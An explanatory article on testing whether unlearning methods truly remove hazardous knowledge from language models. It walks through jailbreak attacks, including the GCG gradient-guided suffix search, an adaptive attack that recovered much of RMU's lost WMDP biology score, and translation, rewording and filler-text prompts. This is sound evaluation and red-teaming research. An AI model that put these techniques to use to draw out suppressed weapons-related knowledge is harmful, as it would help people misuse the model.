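# Prompt-based jailbreak attacks as a test of whether a language model's harmful capabilities have been removed

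## What capability suppression is and how prompts are used to test it

Capability suppression is any change to a language model that stops it from showing a capability, whether or not the change removes the underlying knowledge. A language model is a neural network that continues text. It splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through many layers of arithmetic, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Its weights are the billions of numbers that determine this arithmetic, and they store what the model has learned. Its activations are the intermediate results for a given input. Developers set the weights mainly in pretraining, on trillions of tokens from the internet, and the amount of text makes it almost impossible to discard every document on pathogens, malware or toxic chemicals.

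Developers who suppress a dangerous capability usually check their work with jailbreaks, which are prompts built to get a model past its safeguards. The tester asks the altered model questions with added text around them and sees whether the lost answers come back. A model can fail every question on a topic whether the capability has been suppressed or removed, and removal is the stronger result because the knowledge is no longer in the weights. How much the test proves depends on this difference.

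### Refusal training, unlearning and data filtering

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests without trying to remove the underlying knowledge. One common technique, direct preference optimization (DPO), takes two responses to the same question and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO to compare this approach with unlearning. For each hazardous question, they used a stock refusal as the preferred response and the correct answer as the rejected one.

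In data filtering, developers remove hazardous documents before pretraining, so the model never learns from them. Unlearning is further training meant to make a finished model lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. It needs a forget set of texts whose content the model should lose and a retain set of texts whose content it should keep. For biology, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, took the forget set from research papers on PubMed and used general Wikipedia text as the retain set.

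Li and colleagues argued for unlearning by pointing to weaknesses in the alternatives. Adversarial prompts get past refusal training, and anyone able to fine-tune a model (train it further on a small set of examples) can teach it material that was filtered out of its training data. They argued that an unlearned model would lack the dangerous knowledge even after a successful jailbreak, but that holds only if unlearning really removes the knowledge. Anyone with the weights can also retrain an unlearned model, and Li and colleagues accept that their proposal does not deal with relearning in models whose weights are public.

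A method can suppress a capability well enough to score highly on a benchmark without removing any of the underlying knowledge. Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, for example, uses a detector to flag prompts on a forbidden topic, then scrambles their numerical encoding before the main model processes them. It outperformed the other methods on the benchmark that Łucki and colleagues used, but they excluded it from their study of unlearning because it doesn't change the model's weights, so any hazardous knowledge remains in the model.

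### Degrees of forgetting

The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) describes levels of unlearning that range from suppressing a model's outputs to removing the underlying knowledge. At the lowest level, behavioral suppression, the model stops producing the targeted material under ordinary prompts, but adversarial prompts may recover it. At the next level, the model's internal representations of the material are weaker, but partial recovery may still be possible. At the highest level, neither the outputs nor the representations contain anything attributable to the deleted data. The survey places most gradient-based methods at the lowest level.

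Seven methods recur in the experiments, and several are based on gradient ascent, which lowers the probability of each next token in the forget set, where ordinary training would raise it. Used alone, gradient ascent tends to severely damage the model's general abilities, so Gradient Difference (GradDiff) combines it with ordinary training on the retain set. Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) also moderates gradient ascent. It in effect multiplies each step by 2r^β / (1 + r^β), where β is a positive constant and r is the probability the model now gives a forget-set text divided by the probability it gave before unlearning. This factor equals 1 at the start and shrinks toward 0 as the text becomes unlikely, so NPO gradually stops lowering the text's probability, while plain gradient ascent would continue. SimNPO is a simplified variant of NPO.

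The remaining methods work differently:

- RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) retrains a few early layers so that hazardous text produces activations close to a fixed noise vector, while harmless text produces the same activations as before.
- RR (Representation Rerouting, also known as circuit breaking) sends the activations that a forbidden topic produces in a direction at right angles to their old one.
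- ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to imitate one that is ignorant of the topic.
- TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) simulates an attacker who fine-tunes the model for a few steps, and trains the model to withstand that.

Researchers disagree about which of these methods aim at removal. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey that sorts methods by intention, counts GradDiff and NPO as attempts at removal and RMU as an attempt at suppression. It adds that legal deletion duties may demand removal, whereas keeping harmful knowledge from users may need only control of the output. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026), a position paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, instead classes NPO as suppression of output likelihood and RMU as obfuscation of internal representations. *SoK* also reviews findings that many removal methods behave like suppression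 in practice, so the intention behind a method doesn't settle its effect, and finding out requires testing the model.

### The WMDP benchmark and its scoring

Most of the tests use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, which Li and colleagues released in 2024. It has 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them, at a cost of more than $200,000. A public list of dangerous questions would help attackers, so the writers chose knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to or a component of dangerous knowledge, and experts removed anything sensitive.

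A score on such proxies may not track the real hazard, so the developers checked it with 122 biology questions that they had withheld as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on the withheld questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This supports the proxy as a measure of knowledge, but says less about what a person could do with that knowledge. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a high score may be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps, though a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse.

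Most unlearning experiments on WMDP leave out chemistry. Li and colleagues were unsure that the benefit of unlearning it would outweigh the damage to general ability, and Łucki and colleagues used only the biology and cybersecurity questions. *ICCU* (2026) notes that WMDP overlaps so heavily with pretraining data that unlearning can start from an off-the-shelf model. With benchmarks built on invented facts, researchers must first teach the model the material. Recent models know much of the material in WMDP, with four open models scoring between 78% and 86% on the biology questions in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026).

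Guessing scores 25%. An experimenter therefore hopes to see accuracy fall to about that level on WMDP and stay where it was on a general test, usually MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 academic and professional subjects. Łucki and colleagues did this with Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. These are their scores before any attack:

| Version of Zephyr-7B | WMDP biology | MMLU |
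|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.4% | 58.1% |
| RMU | 29.9% | 57.1% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.1% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 49.7% |

The refusal-trained model scored lowest on hazardous biology, even though nobody had tried to remove its knowledge. An ordinary WMDP score therefore cannot distinguish lost knowledge from withheld knowledge. Guessing on 1,273 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the 29.9% score is about four standard errors above the 25% expected by chance, too far to be noise alone. Some knowledge may remain, or the wording of the options may give away a few answers.

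Scores also depend on how the experimenter reads the answer. The experimenter can let the model write and look for its choice in the text, or can take whichever of the letters A, B, C and D has the highest probability as the next token. If a model gives 95% to the opening word of a refusal, 3% to C and 2% to the other three letters combined, the first method yields a refusal and the second yields C. Li and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues both compare letters, and Łucki and colleagues do so specifically to detect knowledge that a model still has when it refuses to answer.

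Both ways of reading the answer can bias the score. When letters are compared, a model gets credit for an answer even if it would have written gibberish, as RMU models tend to do on hazardous topics, so the score can overstate the help a user would get. The comparison also misses some of what refusal training hides. The DPO model above scored 27.9% by letters, presumably because its training had lowered the probability of the correct letter as well as raising that of the refusal.

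When the test items are open-ended requests, experimenters report an attack success rate, the share of requests for which the attack produced the forbidden output. The rate depends on who or what judges the outputs and on the number of tries per request. Allowing several tries is misleading with multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses at random among four options will choose the right answer at least once in ten independent tries on about 94% of questions.

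### Attacks that change only the text

An input-space attack changes only the text given to the model. The attacker may add words before or after a question, rephrase it, or spread it over a conversation. A model tampering attack changes the model's weights or activations directly, for example by fine-tuning.

Attacks differ in what the attacker can read as well as in what the attacker can change. With white-box access, attackers can read the weights and compute gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would alter the output. With black-box access, they see only outputs, which may be bare text or may include next-token probabilities that can help guide an automated search. A gradient search needs white-box access, but the string it finds is ordinary text that anyone can paste into a chat window. An attacker can therefore search on an open model and try the result on a closed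 one, though it may not work there.

| Family | How the attack text comes about | Access needed | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-guided token search | Gradients suggest token swaps; the search keeps those that make the wanted output likelier | White-box: weights and gradients | GCG, AutoPrompt |
| Token search without gradients | The search extends several candidate strings token by token and keeps the best | Black-box, with token probabilities | BEAST |
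| Rewording and added context | A tester paraphrases or translates the question, or surrounds it with other text | Black-box, text only | Translation, worked examples placed before the question |
| Prompts written by another model | A second model drafts a prompt, receives the result and revises | Black-box, text only | PAIR |
| Human conversation | A person probes over several turns and adjusts to the replies | Black-box, text only | Manual red-teaming |

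Attacks in any of these families can also be universal or adaptive. A universal attack is one fixed piece of text meant to work on many questions, including ones not used to find it. An adaptive attack is one that its designers have reworked for the particular defense being tested.

### What success and failure prove

If a model's weights no longer held the knowledge, no prompt that leaves out the answers could raise its accuracy above the level expected without that knowledge. So if an attack using such a prompt does raise accuracy above that level, the weights still held at least some of the knowledge, and whoever altered the model had suppressed the capability without removing it.

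The inference is valid, but its premises can fail in practice. The prompt may contain the answer, or it may push the model to the correct option whether or not the model knows it, which is called answer forcing. A search that has access to the correct option for one question and can try thousands of strings may find one that gets the right letter from a model with no relevant knowledge. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, guard against this by using universal attacks, on the reasoning that one fixed string cannot encode the answers to questions it was never fitted to. In one of their searches, they also placed the attack text between the question and its options so that the search could not leak the options into the string.

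A failed attack licenses much less. Write s(p) for the model's accuracy with attack text p, P for the set of all texts the model can accept, and T for the texts that somebody tested. Since T is a part of P,

max of s(p) over T ≤ max of s(p) over P.

The best result in testing is a lower bound on the worst case, and it doesn't limit how much higher the worst case could be. This is Che and colleagues' main criticism of prompt-based evaluation. They note that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, about the size of Llama 3's, there are 128,000^20 such strings, or roughly 10^102. A tester who had tried a billion strings a second since the Big Bang would have covered about one part in 10^75 of them.

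That number somewhat overstates how hard testing is. Nearly all of those strings are nonsense that does nothing, and a search that follows gradients or imitates human persuasion tries far more promising strings than a blind search does. A failed attack is therefore some evidence, and it is stronger evidence if the same attack regularly succeeds on models known to have the capability. But it is evidence about how good the search is, and the inequality can't be used to turn that evidence into an upper bound on s(p).

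Łucki and colleagues object to black-box testing on a related ground. Unlearning is supposed to change the weights, but many evaluations check only that the information is hard to extract. They consider unlearning to have failed if there is at least one way to recover significant accuracy, either without updating the weights or by updating them on data that has little to do with the hazardous topic. Like the ban on answers in the prompt, the restriction on training data ensures that the attacker has not simply taught the model the information again.

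### How much came back

Raw accuracy under attack is hard to compare across models that started from different levels. A more useful number is the share of the gap recovered:

(accuracy under attack − suppressed accuracy) / (original accuracy − suppressed accuracy).

Suppose a model scores 70% on hazardous biology before unlearning, 30% after it, and 50% under attack. The attack has recovered (50 − 30) / (70 − 30), or half, of the lost score. If the model had originally scored 50%, the same 20-point gain would be a full recovery.

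The ratio is less reliable when the gap is small, because a few questions either way can change it a lot. Li and colleagues measured Zephyr-7B at 65.5% on biology but only 42.9% on cybersecurity, which is less than half as far above chance. Łucki and colleagues give their main results for biology for this reason. A good prompt can also help a model that nobody has suppressed, so some of what looks like recovered knowledge may be better test-taking. The best input-space attack that Che and colleagues tried raised the unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 70% to 75%. If the attack on the invented model had the same effect on its original version, the fairer denominator would be 75 − 30, and the share would fall from 50% to 44%.

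### The dispute over the word "unlearning"

The argument from a successful attack relies on what an ignorant model would score, and researchers disagree about which ignorant model to use. The disagreement goes back to the origins of the term "unlearning", which began as a response to privacy law. When a person demands the deletion of their data, the developer wants a model that behaves as if it had never trained on that data. Let D be the training data and F the part to delete. The developer could retrain from scratch on D without F, but this is expensive, so an unlearning algorithm adjusts the existing model instead. It succeeds if the adjusted model is statistically indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained without F.

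Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "unlearning" for this guarantee. They consider stopping a model from helping with weapons a different task, because its target is defined by a policy rather than a list of documents. Someone has to decide, for example, whether forgetting how to make a bomb covers only step-by-step instructions or also broadly relevant chemistry. They say WMDP measures capability suppression. They concede that suppression is valuable, and often sufficient when the only risk is that users will see the content. They would accept "unlearning" as an umbrella term if authors tied each variety to an explicit guarantee.

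Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) accept the distinction in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* but swap the names. They call the privacy task "untraining" and reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behavior, so that the model matches one that never trained on any instance of it. The forget set is only a sample of those instances. In their example, a dataset of shapes contains many circles. A new model trained without two of them achieves perfect untraining but not unlearning, because it still recognizes circles, including the two it never saw.

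The definition chosen affects what a jailbreak can show. If the goal was to delete certain papers, a model that answers a virology question under attack may be behaving as it should, since a model retrained without those papers might have learned the answer from other sources. A tester would have to run the same attack on the retrained model before calling the result a failure. If the goal was to remove the topic, the tester should instead compare against a model never trained on the topic, and any accuracy beyond that model's counts against the method.

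For hazardous knowledge, the broader goal is the relevant one, and the terminology of Triantafillou and colleagues fits safety research better than that of Yoon and colleagues. But Triantafillou and colleagues' definition is hard to apply because it requires a complete set of the training examples that express the behavior, which they acknowledge may be impossible to specify in practice. The survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a request to forget need not identify any training subset, because a fact or capability may come from unknown records. Testers who lack the complete set can't retrain a model without those examples, so they have no reference score. The standard of Łucki and colleagues requires neither the set nor a retrained model, which makes it the easiest to use, but it can only show that unlearning failed, not that it worked.

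## Gradient-guided token search: GCG against the RMU unlearning method

In early 2024, Li and colleagues attacked an unlearned model with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), an automated search already known for breaking refusal training. The model produced only gibberish, and the failed attack served as evidence that unlearning works. Later that year, Łucki and colleagues adapted the search to RMU and recovered about 70% of the score that an RMU model had lost on hazardous biology. Much of the knowledge was still in the weights, but the standard search had little chance of reaching it.

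### How GCG finds its text

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced GCG, an attack designed to defeat refusal training. GCG adds a suffix, a short and usually unreadable string of tokens, to the user's unchanged request.

Zou and colleagues set the search's target output to the opening of a compliant reply, "Sure, here is" followed by a restatement of the request, because a model that begins this way usually goes on to give the rest of the answer. A complete harmful answer would be a worse target because it would tie the search to one wording of one answer. A single word such as "Sure" is too loose, because a suffix that changes the subject and asks for a joke would also make that word likely.

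Write x for the whole input, including the suffix, and y for the target opening. The loss is

L(x) = −log p(y | x),

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model answers x with exactly y. The loss is 0 when the model is certain to produce the target and grows as the target becomes less likely. GCG lowers it by repeating four steps:

1. **Gradient.** The model receives each token as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry for every token in the vocabulary, holding a 1 for the token in use and 0 everywhere else. For each position in the suffix, GCG computes the gradient of the loss with respect to this list. Each entry of the gradient estimates how the loss would change if the corresponding token stood in that position.
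2. **Shortlist.** At each position, GCG keeps the k tokens with the most negative entries.
3. **Trial.** It draws B swaps at random from the shortlists, each replacing one token, and runs the model on every altered input to obtain the true loss.
4. **Selection.** It keeps the swap with the lowest loss and returns to the first step.

The trial is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a token is a large one. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) describes a typical run as 500 steps of 512 trials each to build a 20-token suffix. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 20 positions allow 640,000 single swaps, so each step tries fewer than one in a thousand of them. GCG uses the gradient to narrow down which swaps to try, so if the gradient carries no information, GCG amounts to trying random swaps and keeping the best.

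To make a universal suffix, Zou and colleagues sum the losses for several requests. The search starts with one request and adds the next once the suffix works on all the current ones.

GCG's direct predecessor is *AutoPrompt* (Shin and colleagues, 2020), which aimed to draw out knowledge that a language model already had. That aim is closer to the purpose of a capability test than breaking refusals is. AutoPrompt adds a set of "trigger" tokens to every prompt and uses the same kind of gradient estimate as GCG to find replacements that make the correct label more likely. It first picks one position and tries replacements only there, while GCG samples replacements from all positions at once. With the same number of trials per step, this change raised the rate at which Zou and colleagues made an open chat model produce the exact harmful string they wanted from 25% with AutoPrompt to 88% with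 GCG.

### The RMU loss

RMU works on a model's activations, and its loss has two parts:

L = L_forget + α · L_retain

L_forget = average over texts in D_forget of (1/n) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − c·u‖²

L_retain = average over texts in D_retain of (1/n) Σ ‖M_updated(t) − M_frozen(t)‖²

The symbols have these meanings:

- D_forget and D_retain are the forget set and the retain set.
- n is the number of tokens in a text, t is one of those tokens, and Σ adds up the results for all of them.
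- M_updated(t) is the vector of activations that the model in training produces for token t at one chosen layer, ℓ.
- M_frozen(t) is the vector that an untouched copy of the original model produces at the same layer.
- u is a vector of length 1 in a random direction. The developer draws it once, before training, and never changes it.
- c is a constant that sets the length of the target vector c·u.
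- ‖·‖² is the squared distance between the two vectors.
- α is a constant that sets how much the retain part counts.

Minimizing the forget part gives every token of a hazardous text nearly the same large, meaningless vector, while the retain part keeps the activations for harmless text nearly unchanged. In *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) used c = 6.5 and α = 1,200 and found that RMU works well only in early layers. In the middle and later layers, the activations are already longer than c, and training then fails to move them to the target.

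This loss doesn't measure whether the hazardous facts remain in the weights. Training changes only layer ℓ and the two layers before it, which are layers 5, 6 and 7 of 32 in the RMU version of Zephyr-7B. The other 29 layers keep their original weights and any knowledge stored in them. The model fails to use that knowledge because the later layers now receive noise as input.

Arditi and Chughtai (2024), in *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, ran hazardous prompts through Zephyr-7B before and after RMU and compared the activations layer by layer. The activations began to differ sharply just after the layer that RMU targets, where those of the RMU model suddenly became much larger. They describe RMU as flooding the model with "junk" in hazardous contexts and doing nothing otherwise.

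### The attack that failed

Li and colleagues tested their method's robustness on Yi-34B, an open model with 34 billion parameters, and reported the test under the method's earlier name, CUT. They took one biology question and one cybersecurity question from WMDP and changed the wording slightly so that the original model refused to answer. GCG overcame the original model's refusals in fewer than 50 steps. The unlearned model still produced gibberish after 2,500 steps, which took more than seven hours on one high-end graphics processor.

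In their paper, Li and colleagues called this "a signal towards the resilience" of the method. On the benchmark's public web page, they wrote more confidently that after unlearning "even jailbreaking fails to elicit hazardous information". Two prompts and one attack are little evidence for such a broad claim.

The experiment included a control, since the same attack worked on the original model. But only the original model was refusing, so the control showed that GCG could overcome a refusal, which is what Zou and colleagues built it to do. It gave no reason to think GCG could undo the unlearned model's scrambled activations.

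A second test also seemed to show that RMU had removed the knowledge. Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from a model's activations, on half of the WMDP questions and tested them on the other half. On RMU models, the probes did only slightly better than chance. But this result, like the first, would also be expected if noise had swamped the activations, even if the weights still contained the knowledge.

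### Why the search failed

Dang and colleagues explained the failure mathematically. Let h be the activations at layer ℓ. The attacker's loss depends on the suffix only through h, so the gradient for any token is a product of two factors: how much the loss changes with h, and how much h changes with the token. They assume that in a well-unlearned model every token of a hazardous text produces

h = c·u + ε,

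where ε is a small random error. Since the developer fixed c and u before training, c·u is the same for every token. Swapping one token for another hardly changes h, the second factor is close to zero, and so is the gradient. GCG's shortlist is then little better than a random list.

Dang and colleagues' explanation of RMU's robustness is plausible, though they reported no new GCG runs to support it and relied instead on the experiment by Li and colleagues. But the argument would apply equally to a model whose later layers had kept every hazardous fact. It shows that gradient-guided search gets poor directions from the model, which is a much weaker claim than that no prompt can extract the hazardous knowledge.

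Łucki and colleagues also found a fault in the attack that perfect gradients would not have fixed. They gave the RMU model a hazardous question and the beginning of a correct answer, as though the model had already agreed to help. They tried beginnings of various lengths, and the model continued with gibberish every time. GCG optimizes the prompt only to make the model start with a compliant phrase, and on an RMU model that start does not lead to a useful answer.

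The attack text was also in the wrong place. In one test question, the first 22 tokens produced distinct activations, much as they would in any model. From the 23rd token, "vir" (the start of "virulence"), nearly all the activations pointed in almost the same direction, including those of harmless words. In this type of language model, a token's activations depend on earlier tokens but not later ones, so a suffix placed after the hazardous word can't prevent the noise from starting.

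### The refitted attack

Łucki and colleagues started with a newer method related to GCG and redesigned it to address these faults. They put the attack text before the question, where it could influence how the model processed the hazardous words. The text still had to make certain words likely, but it now also had to bring the unlearned model's internal activations close to those of the original model. For RMU, they made further adjustments to catch the noise early.

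They fitted the attack to six biology questions that the original Zephyr-7B had answered correctly and the unlearned model had missed, then measured accuracy on all 1,273 biology questions in WMDP, where the original scores 64.4%. The last column gives the share recovered in chat format, where the questions are wrapped in the markers that a chat interface adds and the original scores 63.5%.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | Before attack | Under attack | Share of the gap recovered | Share recovered in chat format |
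|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 53.9% | 24.0 / 34.5 = 70% | 62% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 46.0% | 16.5 / 34.9 = 47% | 55% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 49.0% | 21.1 / 36.5 = 58% | 53% |

For RMU, a gain of 24 points means about 305 more correct answers, and at most six of those can come from the six questions used to fit the attack. So even if the search, which used the original model as a guide, put the answers to those six questions into the attack text, excluding them would barely change the gain.

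Two smaller effects could have inflated the figures, though neither is nearly large enough to account for the result. Łucki and colleagues built at least 24 attack texts for RMU, with varying success. If they chose the best one by its score on the same questions, luck might explain two or three points of the gain. Some of the gain may also come from better test-taking, which can't be ruled out because they report no score for the original model under attack. If the attack raised that model's score by five points, the share for RMU would fall from 70% to about 61%.

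On cybersecurity the attack raised RMU from 27.7% to 35.3%, against 42.6% for the original. That is about half of a much smaller gap.

The table is less useful for ranking the methods. Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO because several of their attacks recovered less from it than from the others. In the plain format, NPO does look more robust than refusal training. In chat format, refusal training does better, but the margin is too small to mean much. The attack on RMU was tailored to it, and nobody knows what equal effort against NPO would have produced. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored the hazardous scores of all three models.

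Łucki and colleagues found several attack texts that worked in one format and failed in the other. With one of them, accuracy was 51.4% in chat format and 31.2% without it. A tester who had tried that text only in the plain format would have concluded that the attack didn't work.

Even the successful attack recovered only part of the knowledge that RMU had left in the model. Arditi and Chughtai had estimated the direction of the "junk" and stopped the RMU model from writing in that direction. This closed about 71% of the gap on biology and 45% on cybersecurity, and they suggested that the rest might be knowledge that RMU had suppressed at a deeper level. Łucki and colleagues then estimated a separate direction for each layer and removed them all. Accuracy on biology rose to 64.7%, slightly above the original model's score. At least on this benchmark, the remaining gap seems to have been due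 to the limits of the first intervention. Both interventions are tampering attacks because they change activations, but the second shows that the model could still score more than ten points higher than it did with the best attack text that Łucki and colleagues found.

They also tried a cruder attack. Inserting stray characters into the questions at regular intervals barely changed accuracy. They then used the model's activations to find the words that triggered the noise, and inserted the same kind of characters only into those words. At one setting, the RMU model came within 2.2 percentage points of the original model on the same garbled questions. The gap may be small partly because the original model does worse on garbled text. Still, the two versions of the attack differed mainly in whether the attacker knew where to put the characters.

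### Correct letters without correct sentences

The attack restored many correct multiple-choice answers but not the model's ability to hold a conversation about them. Łucki and colleagues measured this with perplexity, which is low when a model can easily predict a text. They put each of 24 attack texts before the WMDP questions, had the RMU model write 50 tokens, and computed the perplexity of the result under the original model. Low perplexity meant that the RMU model was writing much as the original might have.

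Among attack texts that brought accuracy to less than about 40%, higher accuracy was associated with more natural writing from the model. Above that level, the association no longer held in chat format, so the attack texts that gave the highest accuracy did not necessarily produce the most natural writing. It was also fairly easy to find an attack text that produced a fluent, confident answer, but the answer was often wrong.

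Scoring multiple-choice answers by letter probably explains much of this. Noise can lower the probabilities of all four letters without changing their ranking. But a written answer needs dozens of good tokens in a row, and the model processes each one before generating the next. A useful answer about a hazardous topic is full of words that trigger the noise, so writing it disrupts the tokens that follow.

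Łucki and colleagues saw this without any attack when they asked the RMU model how to protect oneself from bacteria. The model began with sensible advice about washing hands, then made spelling mistakes, and ended in nonsense. If, for example, an attack text gives each new token a 98% chance of avoiding the noise, a one-letter answer will nearly always come through, but a 50-token answer will be intact only about 36% of the time.

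An attacker who can get only answer letters from a model must already have the candidate answers, so the 53.9% score is better evidence of what the weights retain than of the risk of misuse. The same experiments cast doubt on tests that score an attack by looking for compliant phrases or by asking another model to judge the reply. Such a test may count a fluent but false reply as a success, or record a failure when the model has the right answer but can't write it legibly.

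### Misleading gradients in image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers had made a similar mistake years before. Attackers use gradients to find small changes to an image that make a classifier mislabel it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye and colleagues examined nine defenses from a leading machine learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. These defenses kept attackers from getting useful gradients, but images that would fool the classifier still existed, and the researchers developed attacks that could find them.

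The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists three ways defenses can interfere with gradients: they can make them incorrect or nonexistent, randomize them, or make them explode or vanish. On Dang and colleagues' account, RMU resembles defenses that make gradients vanish, but its gradients vanish because the activations hardly depend on the input any more. In image defenses, gradients often vanish because the defense passes its input through a network many times.

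According to *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020), a standard warning sign that a defense is probably obfuscating gradients is that black-box attacks succeed where white-box attacks fail, since an attacker who can see more should not do worse. This sign might not have exposed RMU, because Łucki and colleagues also tried paraphrasing, translation and other simple tricks on it early on, with little effect. A tester could have seen both white-box and black-box attacks fail and mistaken this for confirmation that the defense worked.

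Security researchers conclude that a defense should be tested with adaptive attacks, and results from October 2025 still supported this. Nasr and colleagues redesigned attacks for 12 recent defenses and reported success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. Those defenses targeted refusals and hijacked instructions, and most were not claimed to remove knowledge, but one of them was circuit breaking (RR). Nasr and colleagues also consider gradient-based attacks on language models still unreliable, and generally recommend searches that work directly on text. If they are right, a failed GCG run is weak evidence that any defended model is robust, even one whose gradients are sound.

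Adaptive attacks are much better at refuting a claim that a capability has been removed than at ranking unlearning methods, because they take skilled work for each defense and there is no agreed point at which the attacker has tried hard enough. A developer who wants to compare ten methods needs one fixed procedure, but a method can block a fixed procedure by accident, as RMU blocked GCG.

### The black-box objection

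A defender of RMU can reply that Łucki and colleagues tested it against a stronger attacker than it was designed to withstand. Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that keep their weights private. They assume an attacker who sees output tokens and probabilities but not activations, and the company can apply unlearning just before deployment, even after a customer has fine-tuned the model. Łucki and colleagues had the weights, the gradients and a copy of the model from before unlearning, and they acknowledge that this is more access than Li and colleagues assumed.

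The objection is right that the 53.9% figure does not estimate what an ordinary customer could extract from a closed model, because such a customer could not have run the search. But the customer might still be able to use attack text built on another model, because such text can transfer. Zou and colleagues built suffixes on small open models and tried them on commercial ones, with success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, though only 2.1% on Claude. Those were 2023 models with refusal training, so the numbers may not carry over to unlearning. However, the garbled questions that Łucki and colleagues had fitted to Zephyr-7B also improved the accuracy of an RMU version of Mixtral-8x7B, a larger model, by up to 29%.

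Li and colleagues' claims also covered white-box access. They wrote that unlearning could remove hazardous knowledge from open models before release, and anyone who downloads such a model has white-box access to it. They set aside the risk that users would retrain the model, but the improved GCG attack involves no retraining. It does use the original model, which an open release might not include, although Łucki and colleagues argue that an attacker could make a substitute by fine-tuning the unlearned one. Li and colleagues also offered the failure of GCG, itself a white-box attack, as evidence of RMU's robustness, so they can't easily dismiss the success of an improved version on the grounds that it needs the same access.

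The attacker's access hardly matters to whether a capability has been removed. Łucki and colleagues used gradients and activations to find the text, but the model answered the questions from its own weights. An RMU co-author came close to accepting this in a reply to Arditi and Chughtai. The co-author defended the black-box threat model but was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning, and suggested that "circuit breaking" might be the better description.

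## Rewording, translation and filler text

Łucki and colleagues needed a model's weights and a copy of the original model to build their attack text, but simpler attacks need neither. A tester rewords the question, translates it or puts irrelevant text in front of it, and does the same for every question. Putting a few paragraphs of Hindi before an English question undid most of the effect of the unlearning method ELM. Most of the other attacks of this kind recovered little, and some of the largest reported gains came from models that had only started to answer in the right format.

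### Why new wording might get through

An unlearning method trains a model on a limited sample of text, which for WMDP biology means research papers in English. The model can meet the training objective by reacting to features of that sample, such as its vocabulary or language, without losing the underlying knowledge. It might then answer normally when a question lacks those features.

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, ran the opposite test. They replaced one wrong option in harmless MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a term that appears often in the forget set. The original Zephyr-7B generally did slightly better on the changed questions, but the RMU version's accuracy fell by 28%, to near the level of guessing. Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, compare such terms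 to the triggers of a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes a model misbehave when a certain word appears. They conclude that unlearning methods "hide rather than erase" knowledge.

Thaker and colleagues found that Embedding-Corrupted Prompts, which uses a detector to decide which questions to scramble, relied on an even more superficial cue. The standard testing software opens each question with a line naming its subject. The harmless subjects tended to have "college" in their names and the hazardous ones didn't, and the detector had learned to tell them apart by that word. Without the opening line, the detector was right only 37% of the time, which is worse than chance.

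*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* had proposed testing in other languages by early 2024. Later that year Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, assembled a larger set of recipes, and most of the later tests borrow from it:

| Change to the prompt | Why it might work | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday words replace technical terms | Takes out likely trigger words | The question may lose details needed to answer it |
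| Letters such as X and Y stand for technical terms | The question itself no longer contains the terms | The terms still appear in the definitions at the start |
| The question becomes a poem or a conversation | It no longer resembles an exam or a research paper | Most technical terms stay, and so do the answer options |
| Translation | Changes almost every token | The model may read the language badly, or process the same idea in the same way |
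| Filler text before the question | Changes the context in which the model reads the question | The question is the same |
| Five answered questions on other subjects | Shows the model what an answer looks like | It may improve only the form of the answer |

### Higher scores without more knowledge

Doshi and Stickland tested RMU and LLMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the forget set with a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other text. They used both methods to make Zephyr-7B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct unlearn either the WMDP topics or biology articles from Wikipedia. They then attacked the models with 25 rewordings, 11 of them translations, and 17 sets of worked examples from subjects such as law and marketing. For each model, they reported the prompt that gave the highest accuracy.

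Doshi and Stickland's most striking result is a 1,750% increase in accuracy for the LLMU version of Llama, which went from 1.0% to 17.8% on cybersecurity when the questions were in Farsi. Even 17.8% is below the 25% expected from guessing. A model can score as low as 1.0% only if it usually fails to choose an option, and they counted every question without a readable answer as wrong.

Accuracy on this scoring is a product:

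accuracy = share of questions answered × share correct among those answered.

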